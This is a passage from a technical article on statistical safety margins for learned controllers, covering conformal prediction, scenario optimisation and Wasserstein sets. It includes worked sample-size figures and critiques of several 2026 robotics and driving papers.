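The margin clearly helped in the cube and rope tasks. But these results only weakly test the stated probability, because 35 safe runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of 8%. The allowed failure probability was also high, at 40% for the rope and 10% for the other two tasks. The ellipsoid makes the margin more conservative still. If the cube's 10% is divided evenly over ten planned steps, a Gaussian error in 24 dimensions would need a radius of 6.6 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a single linear limit.

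The method requires held-out calibration data, but according to the paper's appendix, the calibration set came from the same expert runs that trained the networks. Networks usually make smaller errors on their training data, which would make the multiplier too small. The planner also takes different actions from the expert. Nath and colleagues address this by keeping the plan inside a region that contains most of the calibration states, but this does not make the errors exchangeable. Their theorem also covers only the latent state, and a separately calibrated network classifies latent states as safe or unsafe.

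### Correcting for the controller's influence

If the designer knows how the mix of situations has changed, *weighted* conformal prediction can correct for it. Each calibration error gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x_i)},$$

the ratio of how likely its situation $x_i$ is now to how likely it was during calibration. The multiplier is the score at which the weights, added up from the smallest score, reach a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the total. The total includes the weight of the new situation, whose unknown score counts as infinite.

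For the controller that spends 30% of its time in corners, each corner error gets a weight of 3 and each straight error 0.78. The multiplier rises from 2.83 to 3.68, which restores the 1% average. A new corner also has a weight of 3, so a finite multiplier there requires about 297 calibration errors instead of 99. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) uses such weights to compare a new treatment with the standard one when the patients differ from those in the calibration data. The paper's tests used a chemical reaction simulator and film ratings, where the program does not steer a machine into new states.

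Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, study a car approaching pedestrians. The car's plan affects how the pedestrians walk, and therefore the errors in their predicted paths. The method divides the possible situations and plans into regions and calibrates each region separately. It assumes that, within a region, the probability that the error falls in any given set changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Across a region of diameter $\Delta$, this probability can change by at most $L\Delta$, so the controller calibrates for a failure probability of $\varepsilon - L\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

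This is practical for the 15% target. A 1% target would require $L\Delta$ to be below 1% in every region, and with $L\Delta = 0.5\%$ each region would need at least 199 measured errors of its own. The assumption also fails where a pedestrian switches abruptly from waiting to crossing.

In the paper's simulations, the collision rate was about 3.5% with ordinary calibration within each region ($L = 0$) and 0.3% with a large enough $L$. These rates do not measure coverage. The main comparison used 200 runs, so a single collision would give a rate of 0.5%, and the paper does not report how many runs produced the 0.3%. Larger regions caused more collisions because many easy cases at low speed diluted the errors at high speed, as the straights did in the corner example.

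The bound and the plan depend on each other, so the program alternates between planning with fixed bounds and looking up the bounds for the new plan. If the new plan violates those bounds, the program returns to the previous plan. Each decision takes about 100 milliseconds.

### Updating the margin during the run

Online methods drop exchangeability altogether. After each step, the controller checks whether the error exceeded the margin and adjusts the failure probability $\varepsilon_t$ that it uses for the next quantile:

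$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \lambda(\varepsilon - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. When $\varepsilon_t$ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and no error can exceed it, so $\varepsilon_t$ never falls below $-\lambda$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t \le \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon_1 + \lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

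With a 1% target, a starting value of 1% and $\lambda = 0.05$, the last term is $1.2/T$. This holds for any sequence of errors, even if they depend on each other or the controller causes them.

However, the bound gives no guarantee for the next step. After one error, $\varepsilon_t$ drops to about −4%, and the margin stays infinite for at least 79 steps. A controller with an infinite margin has no admissible action, so it needs a backup action. The rule counts no errors during these steps, even if the backup action is unsafe.

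Another version, which Avery and colleagues adopt from earlier work, directly adjusts $k$, the number of standard deviations in the margin. It sets $k = \Phi^{-1}((1+A)/2)$, where $A$ is a running total that rises with every violation and falls slightly with every safe step. A total of 0.98 gives $k = 2.33$. With a 1% target and an adjustment speed of 0.05, 1,960 consecutive safe steps from that total would reduce $k$ to zero. The rule raises or lowers the violation rate towards the target, so a long safe period makes the next steps riskier.

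Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use online updating to decide when a safety filter should take over. A neural network estimates a safety value for each state and action. The filter switches to a backup controller when this value, minus the calibrated margin, is too low. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, in which a simulated car drove to successive goals between obstacles:

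| Filter | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| Online margin, 50% target | 54 | 0.96 |
| Online margin, 10% target | 20 | 0.80 |

A step counts as unsafe here if the network's own safety value is too low, whether or not the car hit anything, and the guarantee covers only this learned value. If the network rates a dangerous place as safe both before and after a step, the filter measures no error that would widen the margin. Huriot and colleagues compared their method with only one fixed threshold, so a higher fixed threshold might have achieved part of the improvement.

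### Scenario optimisation

*Scenario optimisation* uses the samples directly, without a model of their distribution. The designer collects $N$ independent samples of the uncertain quantities and looks for the best action that satisfies the safety condition for every one of them. If the problem is convex and the action consists of $d$ numbers, a standard theorem limits the chance that the chosen action has a violation probability above $\varepsilon$ to

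$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With $d = 1$, this is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the same expression as for a series of clean test runs. The braking example therefore needs 299 samples to ensure, with 95% confidence, a violation probability of at most 1%. When the samples come from that example's Gaussian, the computed braking is typically 2.38, compared with the exact 2.19. A plan with ten steps and two commands per step has $d = 20$ and needs about 2,780 samples for a 1% target and 27,900 for 0.1%.

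Each sample can include several limits and time steps, so the method bounds the probability of breaking any of them, which a single cone constraint cannot do. Repeated measurements can supply samples of wind, but not of a car's brake strength, which has only one value. The designer can draw brake strengths from the posterior instead, but the guarantee then depends on the posterior being right, as the Gaussian margin does.

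### Wasserstein sets

A designer can also plan for every distribution close to that of the recorded errors. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. A *Wasserstein set* contains all distributions within a chosen radius $r$ of the recorded one, where $r$ has the same units as the errors.

To construct the worst distribution in the set, move the recorded errors nearest the limit across it until the radius $r$ is used up. To keep the worst-case violation probability at $\varepsilon$, the average gap between the limit and the worst share $\varepsilon$ of the errors must be at least $r/\varepsilon$ (slightly less if some errors already lie beyond the limit). If $\theta$ is the uncertain vector, this adds a term $(r/\varepsilon)\,\|a(u)\|$ to the margin, which keeps the cone form, but the term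 becomes ten times larger when $\varepsilon$ is ten times smaller.

Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, calculate the radius from the data:

$$r = g + D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

Here $g$ bounds the average distance between the true distribution and $N$ samples from it, $D$ is the largest possible difference between two errors, and $\beta$ is the chance that the second term is too small. Suppose the errors are Gaussian but cut off at four standard deviations, so that $D$ is 8, and $\beta$ is 0.1%. Even without $g$, the number of standard deviations required is large:

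| Samples | Radius | $k$ for 1% | $k$ for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.149 | 17.5 | 152 |
| 1 million | 0.015 | 4.1 | 18.2 |
| 100 million | 0.0015 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

A multiplier of only 4 would cover the worst case, because no error can be larger. The Wasserstein set is therefore useful for the 1% target only with more than a million samples, and even 100 million are too few for the 0.1% target.

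Gracia and colleagues used 100 million samples for simulated robots with linear dynamics. Their guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and limits the risk at each time step, not over the whole run. The paper gives the required probability of safety as 0.01, which apparently means an allowed risk of 1%. In a passage 0.3 units wide, the best version of their planner found a path in all 100 attempts, while two planners that used only the mean and covariance found none. With non-Gaussian noise, it succeeded in 33% of attempts. Simulated robots that followed the plans succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. These tests used noise with the same distribution as the samples, so they did not test a change in the noise.

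The paper observes that earlier planners of this kind treated the radius as a setting to tune. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, assume the designer knows the radius, and suggest tuning it if not. They also use a stricter distance, which limits the farthest that any probability mass moves, rather than the average distance. The added margin is then the radius times the steepest rate at which the safety quantity changes with the noise, and it does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. But the assumption is stronger. A Gaussian and a Student-t distribution are infinitely far apart by this measure, so no finite radius would cover mistaking one for the other.

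One safety filter simulates 1,000 possible futures for each moment when it could hand over to a backup controller. It counts the futures that come too close to the limit, calculates an upper confidence bound on the failure probability, and chooses the latest acceptable moment. With 50 candidate moments and 90% confidence, the filter can certify a risk no lower than 0.6%, even if none of the 1,000 futures fails. Certifying 0.1% would take about 6,160 futures per candidate.

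The guarantee applies to each decision, not to the whole run, so the share of unsafe runs can exceed the allowed risk. With an allowed risk of 10%, a simulated vehicle completed only 80% of 25 runs safely, although the true noise lay within the assumed radius. Estimates from 25 runs are imprecise, however. The paper reports the same settings twice, with 88% safe runs in one table column and 92% in another.

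A second test used a racing car model and prediction errors from a commercial racing simulator. Without the filter, the controller completed 92% of 50 half laps safely under Gaussian noise and 76% under the recorded errors. With the filter, it completed 94% under Gaussian noise and 92% under the recorded errors. The recorded errors depended on the car's recent commands, and this test also included errors in the perceived track boundary, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the errors were Gaussian. Cherenson and colleagues had not proved the backup controller safe either, so the full guarantee did not apply.

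### Compared with the Gaussian margin

The Gaussian margin needs far less data because its formula supplies the tail. The table gives the number of independent errors needed for a limit on one quantity:

| Method | 1% target | 0.1% target | What the solver receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance estimated | about 10 ($k = 2.76$) | about 10 ($k = 4.14$) | one cone constraint |
| Split conformal | 99 | 999 | one cone constraint |
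| Scenarios, one command | 299 | 2,995 | one linear constraint per sample |
| Scenarios, 20 commands | 2,780 | 27,900 | one linear constraint per sample |
| Wasserstein set, calculated radius | over 1 million | over 100 million | depends on the method |

The conformal guarantee limits the violation probability on average over data sets, while the scenario guarantee limits it for 95% of data sets.

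Split conformal prediction needs 999,999 recorded errors for a target of one in a million. A controller that makes 50 decisions per second could record that many in less than six hours, but successive errors are rarely independent. If an error lasts for a whole lap, 1,000 errors from ten laps contain about as much information as ten independent errors, which are too few for a target below 9%. A designer who needs a margin further into the tail than the data reach has to assume the tail's shape, as with the Gaussian and extreme value margins.

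Dependence within a run is easier to handle if the designer treats the largest score in each run as one measurement. Then only the runs have to be exchangeable, and 99 runs are enough to limit the chance of exceeding the margin at any point in a run to 1%. Dividing the 1% equally among 100 steps would take 9,999 exchangeable errors. Neither approach covers a new car or a worn tyre unless the calibration runs included such differences.

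Split conformal prediction adds almost no computing time, because the designer sorts the scores in advance. The more elaborate methods are slower. The filter of Cherenson and colleagues took about 20 milliseconds per decision for the simple vehicle, the planner of Nath and colleagues took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds, and the best planner of Gracia and colleagues took an average of 84 seconds to find a path through the narrowest passage.
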